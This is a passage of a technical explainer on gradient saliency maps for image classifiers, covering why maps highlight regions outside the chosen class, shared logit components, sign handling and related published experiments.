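# Why gradient saliency maps highlight regions outside the chosen class, and what reference inputs change

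## What is a gradient saliency map, and where should its highlights fall?

A gradient saliency map, also called a sensitivity map or pixel attribution map, shows how strongly each pixel of an image affects the score an image classifier gives to one class, such as "boat" or "monkey". Bright areas mark pixels where a small change would move the score a lot. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought the method to deep networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and noted that others had used a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. People now use these maps to check what a classifier relies on, in fields such as medical imaging.

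Most viewers expect the highlights to fall on the object. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) turned this expectation into a test. In a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. Real maps often fail this test, with highlights on other objects, on empty regions and along edges. A stray highlight is one that falls outside the region showing the chosen class, and whether it counts as an error depends on what the map is for.

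### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of classifier in this literature, passes these numbers through a series of layers. Convolutional layers slide small filters over the grid and record how well each patch matches each filter. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Training on human-labelled images sets the filters' values.

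The last layer puts out one number per class. These numbers are the logits, or class scores. The network of Simonyan and colleagues distinguished 1,000 classes and so produced 1,000 logits for every image. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives an image the logits 4 for boat, 2 for dog and 1 for teapot. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the dog logit drops to 0 and the other two logits stay the same, the probability of boat rises to about 94%.

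Simonyan and colleagues used the logit when generating artificial images to illustrate a class, because an image can reach a high probability for one class merely by having low scores for the others. They kept the logit for their saliency maps, and much later work has used it too. For example, in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the score before softmax as the quantity to explain whenever there are several classes.

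### The derivative with respect to a pixel

The gradient of the boat logit is a list of derivatives, one for each colour value of each pixel in the image. Each derivative measures how fast the logit changes when that value rises slightly and all the others stay fixed. If raising one value by 0.01 lifts the logit from 4.000 to 4.003, the derivative is about 0.3 units of logit per unit of colour. A negative derivative means that the logit falls as the value rises.

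For a linear classifier the derivatives are easy to read. Its score is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the derivative for each pixel is simply its weight. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and the saliency map is computed from the vector $w$. This vector is specific to the image, so another photograph of a boat has a different $w$. It also describes only the effect of small changes to the image. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a feature can be very important to the score and still have a tiny derivative, because the score has levelled off and a little more or less of the feature barely changes it.

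### Computing the map

The procedure of Simonyan and colleagues has five steps.

1. Run the image forward through the network and keep the intermediate values of every layer.
2. Choose a class. Simonyan and colleagues took the one with the highest score, but the computation works for any class, including one that is nowhere in the picture.
3. Run backwards from the logit of that class to the pixels, applying the chain rule at each layer (backpropagation). This gives the derivatives.
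4. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
5. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three colour values.

The result is a grid with the same height and width as the image. The entry for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over the colour channels. The method takes little compute, because a single backward pass computes the derivatives for all 150,528 colour values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image to make the result more stable.

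ReLU and max-pooling act as gates during the backward pass. A ReLU passes the derivative through where its input was positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Max-pooling sends the derivative only to the position that held the largest value. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives an example with four ReLUs whose inputs were 1, 0, −1 and −10. The derivatives 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above, and only the 0.4 gets through. Which gates are open depends only on the image, so they are the same for any class chosen in step 2.

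Step 4 discards the sign of each derivative, so a pixel that would raise the monkey score if it were brighter looks the same on the map as one that would lower it. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this may do little harm for photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, so the sign may reflect the lighting more than the object. The sign is meaningful for handwritten digits, which are always white in the dataset they used. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of an open-source library of such methods, also treats the absolute value as the measure of importance, and the library returns it by default.

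The colour scale also affects which pixels appear as highlights. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and if they set the top of the scale, the map can look almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile.

### Gradient times input

A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel itself:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

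DEEL-AI's software documentation page *Gradient ⊙ Input* credits multiplying the gradient by the input to Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016, and says its original purpose was to sharpen the maps. The linear case gives a better justification. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, each weight times its pixel value is exactly what that pixel adds to the score. The product is therefore an attribution, the share of the class score that a method assigns to a pixel, whereas the gradient alone measures only how sensitive the score is to that pixel. In a deep network, the shares no longer add up exactly to the score.

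A gradient map and a gradient-times-input map can rank pixels in opposite orders. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 0.5 and a value of 0, and another has a derivative of 0.2 and a value of 1. The gradient map ranks the first pixel higher, but gradient times input ranks the second higher, because it gives the first pixel 0 and the second 0.2. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black has the value 0, a gradient-times-input map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised the ball correctly.

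### Two standards for a map

We can judge a saliency map by whether it outlines the object of the chosen class, or by whether it marks what the class score depends on, anywhere in the image. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, call these localization and faithfulness and argue that success at one is no evidence of success at the other. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly: the map should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region.

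Localization is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers draw a box or mask around the object, then check whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside it (the pointing game) or what fraction of the total brightness does. They can't draw such a mask for faithfulness because, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) write in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, the evidence a model uses is internal and need not coincide with the annotated region. Instead, they delete pixels in order of their brightness in the map and measure how fast the class score falls, or they start from an empty image and put the pixels back. These tests are imperfect because the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, and an image with many pixels deleted is unlike the training data.

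Simonyan and colleagues wrote that the derivative indicates which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which is true by definition for small changes. They then applied a different standard, adding that one can expect such pixels to "correspond to the object location". This is a hypothesis about the classifier, and it holds if the network recognises objects by the objects' own pixels. They relied on it when they used their maps to cut objects out of photographs and to enter an object localisation contest.

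Boats show how the hypothesis can fail. Boats usually appear on water, and, as *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* (2019) explains, a model whose training labels give only the class, without the object's position, has trouble telling the two apart. Imagine a classifier with the boat logit

$$S_{\text{boat}} = 3h + 2w$$

where $h$ measures hull-like shapes in the image and $w$ measures water-like texture. The derivative with respect to a pixel of the sea is then 2 times the derivative of $w$, which is not zero where the pixel affects the texture measure. A map that left the sea dark would give a false account of this classifier. The highlight on the water is stray, and it is correct.

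Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found a real case of this kind in *Analyzing Classifiers*, where they compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on the same photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that averages descriptions of small patches over the whole image and scores the result with a linear function. Most of the heat lay on the boat for the deep network, and on the water below it for the Fisher vector classifier. They made these heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the classifier in shares, rather than with plain gradients, but the point about standards still applies. They had some reason to trust the heatmaps, because the Fisher vector classifier's scores generally fell faster when they disturbed image regions in the heatmap's order than when they disturbed regions at random. They also divided the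 average heat per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it, and read a high ratio as a sign that the classifier uses a lot of context.

A map that outlined the hull for that Fisher vector classifier would score well on localization but mislead anyone who wanted to know how the classifier works. Someone who only wants to find boats in photographs may reasonably prefer such a map. To explain stray highlights, though, we have to judge maps by faithfulness, because every stray highlight lowers a localization score even if the classifier relies on that region.

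Whether a saliency map is faithful depends on which output and which change to the image it is meant to explain. By construction, a gradient map shows exactly how one logit responds to very small changes in the image. Viewers usually want to know something else, such as why the classifier chose "boat" over "dog", or what the boat contributed compared with an image without the boat. A highlight that is accurate for small changes can still mislead them about either of these.

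### Input-dependent bias

Maps for boat, dog and teapot computed from the same photograph typically share some highlights. One name for the part of a map that follows the image's content whichever class is chosen is input-dependent bias. It is unrelated to social bias or to the constant $b$ in the linear formula, which engineers also call a bias. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (Brocki and Chung, 2020) uses the similar term "input bias" more narrowly, for the effect of brightness on maps multiplied by the pixel values.

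Input-dependent bias and stray highlights overlap, but they are not the same. In the boat example, a highlight on the water is stray, but it isn't input-dependent bias if the water is highlighted for "boat" and not for "teapot". The hull, on the other hand, may be highlighted in the maps for all three classes. That highlight looks correctly placed in the boat map, but it is input-dependent bias because it carries no information about boats in particular.

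Several causes can produce the bias:

- All classes share most of the network's computation. The backward pass starts from a different logit for each class, but from there it runs through the same filters and the same open gates.
- Training fits the network to many images at once. A place that held useful evidence in other images can keep its influence on the score when this image shows nothing there.
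- The picture's own edges and brightness can enter the map. In gradient times input they do so directly: a sharp border between black and white in the photograph can leave a sharp border in the product, even where the gradient has none.

These causes call for different remedies. Class contrast compares the maps of several classes and targets what the classes have in common. A reference input, or baseline, is an image that stands for "nothing there". Methods that use one, such as integrated gradients, explain the difference between the actual image's score and the reference's score. The reference may be a black image, the average of the dataset or a blurred copy of the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) describes the values it supplies as uninformative, which is an assumption about both the classifier and the image.

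## Why does the map for one class highlight objects of another?

In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" often highlights the cat too. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) shows a smoothed gradient map for "tiger cat" that highlights both a tiger cat and a bull mastiff. This happens largely because the classifier's last layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of the same internal features, so the maps for different classes combine the same feature gradients with different weights.

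### What all the maps share

The last layer of almost every image classifier is linear. Let $h(x)$ be the list of features just before it, for example 4,096 numbers in VGG16, a convolutional network that appears in many of the experiments below. The logit of class $c$ is

$$S_c(x) = w_c^T h(x) + b_c$$

where $w_c$ holds that class's weight for each feature and $b_c$ is a constant. The chain rule then gives the gradient:

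$$\nabla_x S_c(x) = J(x)^T w_c, \qquad J(x) = \frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x}$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ has a row for every feature and a column for every pixel value. Each entry measures how fast one feature changes as one pixel value rises. $J(x)$ does not depend on the class $c$, so all classes have the same Jacobian for a given image, and only the weights $w_c$ differ.

Each row of $J(x)$ is a gradient map for a single feature, and the map for a class is a weighted sum of these rows:

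$$\nabla_x S_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck} \, \nabla_x h_k(x)$$

A pixel that affects none of the features is dark in every class's map, while one that strongly affects many features tends to be bright in many maps, although positive and negative terms can cancel. The maps for classes $c$ and $d$ differ by $J(x)^T(w_c - w_d)$, which is small if the two classes have similar weights.

In a ReLU network the Jacobian has a simple form. Leaving constants aside, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_l$ and applies a ReLU. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient of such a network as a product of matrices. For a network with $n$ hidden layers, this gives

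$$J(x)^T = W_1^T M_1 \, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_n^T M_n$$

Each $M_l$ is a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every open ReLU gate and a 0 for every closed one. Convolutions fit the formula because they are a kind of matrix multiplication. Max-pooling adds more matrices of zeros and ones, called pooling switches, which mark the position of each largest value. The weights are fixed after training, so the image affects the Jacobian only through the masks and switches.

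Some of this applies to vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention weights to mix information between them. The formula $J(x)^T w_c$ holds for any network with a linear last layer, including a transformer. Transformer layers also add their output to their input, and Sixt and colleagues show that the Jacobian of a network with such residual connections is still a product of one matrix per layer. In a transformer, however, these matrices are not just weights and on/off masks, because attention weights vary continuously with the image and most transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

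Attention weights are often used to explain transformers. The forward pass produces them before anyone chooses a class to explain, so a map of attention weights alone is the same for every class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists several methods that make these maps class-specific by using the gradient of the class score. One of them, Grad-SAM, weights the attention maps by these gradients.

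### A dog, a cat and a fence

Suppose a picture has a dog region $u$, a cat region $v$ and a fence $e$, each with the value 1. A linear classifier gives it these scores:

$$S_{\text{dog}} = 4u + 2v + 4e = 10, \qquad S_{\text{cat}} = 2u + 3v + 4e = 9$$

The gradient of the dog score is $(4, 2, 4)$, so the dog map marks the fence as strongly as the dog, and the cat half as strongly. The cat map is $(2, 3, 4)$, which marks the fence most strongly. Because every region has the value 1, gradient times input gives the same numbers, which add up to the dog score of 10 and the cat score of 9.

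Both animals have fur, which is why the cat raises the dog score. We can make this visible by splitting the scores into four features:

| Feature | Gradient over dog, cat, fence | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, $u + v$ | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Dog's face, $u$ | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Cat's face, $v$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Fence, $e$ | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The second column is the Jacobian, and the last two columns are $w_{\text{dog}}$ and $w_{\text{cat}}$. Multiplying each gradient by its weight for "dog" and adding the results gives $(4, 2, 4)$ again. The whole highlight on the cat comes from the fur feature, which covers both animals and has the same weight for both classes. If the network also had a feather detector, its mask would be 0 on this picture, so it would add nothing to either map.

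Training could give the fence its large weight if dogs and cats often stood in front of fences in the training photographs and teapots did not. The fence would then help distinguish pets from teapots. But it adds 4 to both the dog and cat scores, so it does not help distinguish the dog from the cat.

The highlight on the cat is correct for the dog logit, but it doesn't explain why the classifier preferred "dog" to "cat". *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) describes this as a basic limit of gradient attribution, because a positive gradient shows that a feature supports a class, but the same feature may support others too.

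### Changing the neuron and keeping the masks

The formula doesn't determine how much of a real map comes from the Jacobian and how much from the class weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) by holding the masks and switches fixed while changing the neuron the map was meant to explain.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared three ways of running a network backwards: the ordinary gradient, DeconvNet, and a combination of the two. DeconvNet, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and works back to the pixels by undoing the pooling, removing negative values and applying the filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues had already noticed that this is almost the same computation as the gradient. The difference is at the ReLUs, where the gradient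 method sets the signal to zero if the unit was inactive on the forward pass, and DeconvNet does so if the backward signal is negative. The combination sets it to zero in both cases, and is essentially guided backpropagation.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house forward through AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and stored the masks and switches. At both the last pooling layer and the layer of class scores, they then started separate backward passes from the most active neuron, another neuron chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the layer's neurons. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started from the class scores. They concluded that the masks and switches determine the picture much more than the choice of neuron does.

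Gradient maps had nevertheless been fairly good at finding objects. To explain this, Mahendran and Vedaldi propose that the maps pick out whatever foreground object the network has detected, whichever class neuron starts the backward pass. They supported this with a segmentation test on 4,276 images, using the map of the most active class neuron to separate the object from its background. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned, so for many images no class neuron matched the object exactly. Even so, gradient maps from AlexNet averaged 57% overlap with the true object, compared with 48% for DeconvNet and 46% for a baseline that used the same blurred blob for every image.

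Masks and switches can carry this much information because they record where each filter responded. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the information by training networks to reconstruct the original image from a network's output, with the masks, the switches or both as extra input. Compared with using the masks alone, the reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone and 46% lower with both.

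The neuron-swapping test is weaker evidence than the segmentation test. It relies on comparing pictures by eye, and a photograph of a house can't show whether the highlighting would move from one animal to another.

### Zebras and elephants in one picture

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, used photographs that contained two kinds of animal. They studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that passes the class score back to the pixels in shares. In most layers they used a rule that counts only positive weights. If unit $i$ has the activation $x_i$ and feeds unit $j$ in the next layer with the weight $w_{ij}$, its share of the relevance $R$ is

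$$R_i = \sum_j R_j \, \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}$$

where $z_{ij} = x_i \max(w_{ij}, 0)$ is what unit $i$ adds to unit $j$ through a positive weight.

The first experiment used AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet to produce four maps for each test image, one for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. In pictures of zebras and elephants, VGG16 also produced the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant", with both animals highlighted.

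Gu and colleagues attributed the highlighting of other classes' objects to the masks and switches. Inactive units, which have $x_i = 0$, and positions that max-pooling did not select receive no relevance. The same units therefore receive relevance whichever class is the starting point, and they argued that these units determine the pattern in the map. They gave the same explanation for plain gradients, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, and proposed subtracting a map for the other classes as a remedy.

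### Do the masks alone decide the map?

Gu and colleagues show which units can receive relevance, but not how much each one receives. Two maps can be non-zero at the same pixels and still look different. In a large network almost every pixel feeds some active unit, so the masks probably leave few pixels with zero relevance.

A small calculation shows what else the argument needs. Take two classes whose backward signals start as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and send both through three identical layers. The masks are the same for both classes. Consider two possible matrices for the layers, one with only positive entries and one with a negative entry:

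$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ turns the signals into $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$, which would look like almost the same picture. $B$ turns them into $(-2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$. These are perpendicular, as the starting signals were, so $B$ preserves the information about the class.

Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of the positive case. Under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same vector. In their geometric explanation, the columns of the first matrix span a cone, and each further matrix mixes these columns in positive proportions, which narrows the cone towards a single line. The class then changes only the overall strength of the map, and scaling the map for display removes this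 difference. The positive-only LRP rule satisfies the conditions in fully connected layers, and convolutional layers narrow the cone more slowly. Plain gradients contain negative entries and do not collapse in this way, so Sixt and colleagues explicitly rejected the claim that masks and switches cause the class-insensitivity.

They checked the prediction on 200 images by measuring the structural similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class. Structural similarity equals 1 for identical maps. It was very close to 1 for the methods that collapse, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

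Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had found a similar split between methods. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between their maps. The distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. Their mathematical analysis explains this by showing that, in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whatever class it starts from. This happens because of the extra step that removes negative values on the way back and the small size of the filters. DeconvNet behaves similarly once the network has max-pooling.

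A large distance between two plain gradient maps is weak evidence that they highlight different objects, because Nie and colleagues also found large distances in a network with random weights, whose gradient maps are noise. Two noisy maps can disagree at almost every pixel and still concentrate on the same part of the picture. This may be why Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little difference when they compared the maps by eye, even though Nie and colleagues measured large distances.

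### What happens when the signs disappear

Taking absolute values can also erase differences between classes. With matrix $B$ in the calculation above, the signed results $(-2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ both become $(2, 2)$. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues includes this step, so even a method that carries signed gradients back to the pixels can lose class information when it takes their absolute values.

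*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared maps for the most and the least probable class on 1,000 ImageNet images with VGG16. The least probable class is normally absent from the picture, so they wanted the correlation between the two maps to be near zero. Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, a method equivalent to positive-only LRP, gave correlations close to 1 at every layer tested. When they summed signed values instead, the correlations were negative. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that summing works like a vote, so evidence for one class can count against the other. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) made a similar comparison on two datasets and two networks. Guided backpropagation again came last, methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the class score changes did well, and plain gradients and integrated gradients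 fell in between.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, isolated the effect of signs by changing only how each method handles them. One method, Grad-CAM, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds coarse grids, each showing where one filter responded. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient for the chosen class, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. Khakzar and colleagues applied an absolute value before summing the grids. They also compared guided backpropagation with plain gradients, and positive-only LRP with LRP-0, which keeps the signs and, in ReLU networks, amounts to gradient times input. The table gives the average correlation between maps for the most and least probable classes, using VGG16 on PASCAL VOC photographs.

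| Method | Signs kept | Absolute or positive values only |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Plain gradient and guided backpropagation | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| LRP | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The masks and switches for a given image are the same in both columns, so they can't account for the jump. But together with the weights that all classes share, they may account for part of the 0.44 that remains for plain gradients.

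Grad-CAM with absolute values did even worse in earlier layers, where the correlation rose to between 0.94 and 0.99. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to features being less specific to any class closer to the input. For example, an early filter that detects edges responds to both a zebra and an elephant. The team trained simple linear classifiers on each layer's features and found that accuracy generally rose with depth.

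Khakzar and colleagues also tested whether making a separate map for each class helps. On photographs with several kinds of object, they ran the ordinary pointing game with a separate map for each kind, then ran it again using the top class's map for every object. If the maps really differ, accuracy should fall sharply in the second run. It fell from 74.1% to 48.9% for Grad-CAM, but only from 60.4% to 58.1% for Grad-CAM with absolute values. For plain gradients it fell by less than eight percentage points, from 52.7% to 45.1%. They noted that plain gradient maps still looked insensitive to the class on many images, and that earlier studies contradicted each other on this.

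Even Grad-CAM, with its correlation of 0.03, leaves traces of the wrong animal. *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation* (Fahim, Saqib and colleagues, 2022) points out that the grids of filter responses are the same for every class and only their weights change. If a filter responds to fur, its grid covers both the dog and the cat, so its single weight brightens or darkens both animals together, as the fur feature did in the linear example.

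The result also depends on which classes a test compares. The least probable class is likely to have very different weights $w_c$ from the most probable one, so a method can easily produce different maps for them. In 2025, Williamson and colleagues set a harder test by comparing the two most probable classes. They measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map, for five relatives of Grad-CAM, four convolutional networks and two datasets. To pass, a method needed a median overlap significantly below 50%, and most failed. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because these datasets label each photograph with a single class. If a photograph shows one dog and the top two classes are "terrier" and "poodle", both maps should highlight the dog.

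## Can a map show something the prediction does not depend on?

A map can show something the prediction does not depend on, such as the fence in the picture of the dog and the cat. The fence is as bright as the dog in the dog map, but erasing it lowers the dog and cat logits from 10 and 9 to 6 and 5, so if these are the only classes, the probability of "dog" stays at 0.731. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so anything that raises all of them equally does not affect the probabilities but still appears in every map.

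### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this point in general form. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the logit of every class. Each exponential in the softmax formula gains the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp(S_c)}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = P_c$$

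The new network therefore gives the same probabilities as the old one for every image. It also has the same training loss, because the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is $-\log P_c$ for the correct class $c$. The maps do change:

$$\nabla_x (S_c + g) = \nabla_x S_c + \nabla_x g$$

A shared component is a function $g$ added to all logits. If $g$ is constant, its gradient is zero and the maps don't change, but if it varies with the image, $\nabla_x g$ appears in the map of every class.

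Suppose we add $5v$ to both scores in the example, where $v$ is the cat region:

$$S_{\text{dog}} = 4u + 7v + 4e = 15, \qquad S_{\text{cat}} = 2u + 8v + 4e = 14$$

The dog map changes from $(4, 2, 4)$ to $(4, 7, 4)$, so its brightest region is now the cat. The scores still differ by 1, and the probability of "dog" is still 0.731. In both versions, erasing the cat raises the probability of "dog" to 0.881. The cat therefore counts against "dog", but both maps give it a positive value.

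A network with a linear last layer can have a shared component without any extra parts. Adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to every class's weights adds $\Delta w^T h(x)$ to every logit and $J(x)^T \Delta w$ to every map. In the example, we would raise the weight of the cat's-face feature by 5 for both classes, from 0 to 5 for "dog" and from 1 to 6 for "cat".

Class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, have the same freedom. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) points out that raising one filter's weight equally for all classes brightens every class's map wherever that filter responded. Lowering the weight far enough makes it negative, and many of these methods set negative totals to zero, so a highlight can vanish while the probabilities stay the same. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026)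 proves a similar result for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose values add up to the logit. Adding any one pattern to the maps of all classes leaves the probabilities they imply unchanged.

A deletion test that measures the logit will not reveal a shared component. Deleting the fence lowers the dog logit by 4, which seems to confirm that the highlight on the fence was right. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead. The gradient of the log-probability is also unaffected by $g$, but they show that it can mislead in another way. A tiny, rapid ripple in the loss barely changes the loss's value but can greatly change its gradient.

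### Moving a heatmap to the corner

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, after it had been trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations of all channels at the upper left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit.

In a photograph with a soccer ball, the original network's Grad-CAM heatmap for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball, but the altered network's highlighted the upper left corner. The heatmap for "maze" moved from the lines on the grass to the same corner. A photograph of a dog gave the same result. Both networks produced identical probabilities, and when Lerma and Lucas computed the heatmaps from those probabilities instead of the logits, the two networks' heatmaps were also identical.

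Further training would not repair the altered network. The loss does not depend on the added term, so no error signal passes back through it, and the trainable weights change exactly as they would in the original network. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that it would be hard to notice because the outputs stay the same.

They distinguish this from a network that has learned a misleading cue, such as a watermark on a dataset's horse photographs. Highlighting the watermark would be correct, like highlighting the water in the boat example, but the bright corner in the altered VGG19's map does not show anything about how that network decides.

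Even without an attacker, this freedom could undermine some training methods that penalise highlights on the background to make a network rely on the object. Setpal and Liu note that a network could satisfy such a penalty by shifting all its maps equally, which would leave its predictions as dependent on the background as before. They suspect that this is why two such methods, GALS and EBL, did not help on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds. GALS reached 73.8% accuracy and EBL 74.8%, against 74.8% for ordinary training. On a bird dataset with two classes and a single logit, where the freedom does not exist, GALS raised accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds from 42% to 54%, and EBL raised it to 51%. But with a finer grid of 14 by 14 positions, both methods beat ordinary training on the ImageNet photographs, by 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points, so the freedom can't be the whole explanation.

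### Why real maps have any structure

If the loss places no limit on $g$, gradient maps could in principle look like anything. Yet those of ordinary networks often follow the objects in a photograph. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret treat the logits as a description of how common each image is. They define a joint probability density over images and classes:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{\exp(S_c(x))}{Z}$$

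Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax formula, so every softmax classifier contains such a density model, even though nobody trained it as one. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit is also the gradient of $\log p(x \mid c)$. This gradient shows how to change the pixels to make the image more typical of class $c$.

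Under this interpretation, adding the shared component $g$ changes which images the model treats as common, but not which class it prefers for any of them. A pixel can therefore be bright in the dog map because changing it would make the picture a less natural photograph, even if the pixel does not help distinguish dogs from cats.

Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that gradient maps look sensible when this implicit density is close to the true distribution of photographs. They tested the idea with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. They trained one version with score matching, which fits the gradient of a model's log density to that of the data. Score matching requires the sum of the logit's second derivatives. To save computation, they estimated this sum from the average change in the logit when they added a little noise to the image. They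 trained a second version to push the sum in the opposite direction, which was meant to make the density a worse match for the data, and a third with a penalty on large gradients.

They checked the densities by starting from random inputs, changing the pixels to raise a class's logit, and testing whether an independently trained classifier could recognise the resulting pictures.

| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated pictures recognised |
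|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

They then used each network's gradient map to find its least important pixels, replaced these with the image's mean value, and measured how much accuracy fell. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty lost the least accuracy, and the one trained with reversed score matching lost the most.

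These networks might simply be less affected by damaged images, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test with the ordinary network classifying all the images. Maps from each of the four networks determined which pixels to replace. Maps from the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own maps did. A map can therefore be useful because it reflects the structure of photographs in general rather than the computation of the network it is supposed to explain.

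The experiment supports a link between density and maps but does not establish the cause. Score matching also penalises large gradients, and that penalty alone produced more recognisable pictures, so smoother logits may be responsible for the better maps. The ordinary network's implicit density was also poor, since it assigned higher values to noisy images than to real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should bring the density close to the data. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, may keep gradients small without an explicit penalty.

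### Retraining only the last layer

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of training loss affects maps. They froze pretrained networks, some of them their own, and added a new linear classification layer, called a probe, on top. Any difference between two maps then comes from the probe alone.

The first comparison used two probes whose weights differ by the same vector for every class, so both give the same probabilities for every image. LRP nevertheless produced very different maps from them for the class "bighorn", a wild sheep. In the grid pointing game, which measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the right image in a grid, one probe scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%. The grids in the main tests hold nine images, so a map that spread its attribution evenly would score about 11%. The first probe therefore localized the class fairly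 well, while the second did about as well as chance.

Softmax cross-entropy gives training no reason to prefer one of these layers. Binary cross-entropy does. It treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and turns each logit into its own probability:

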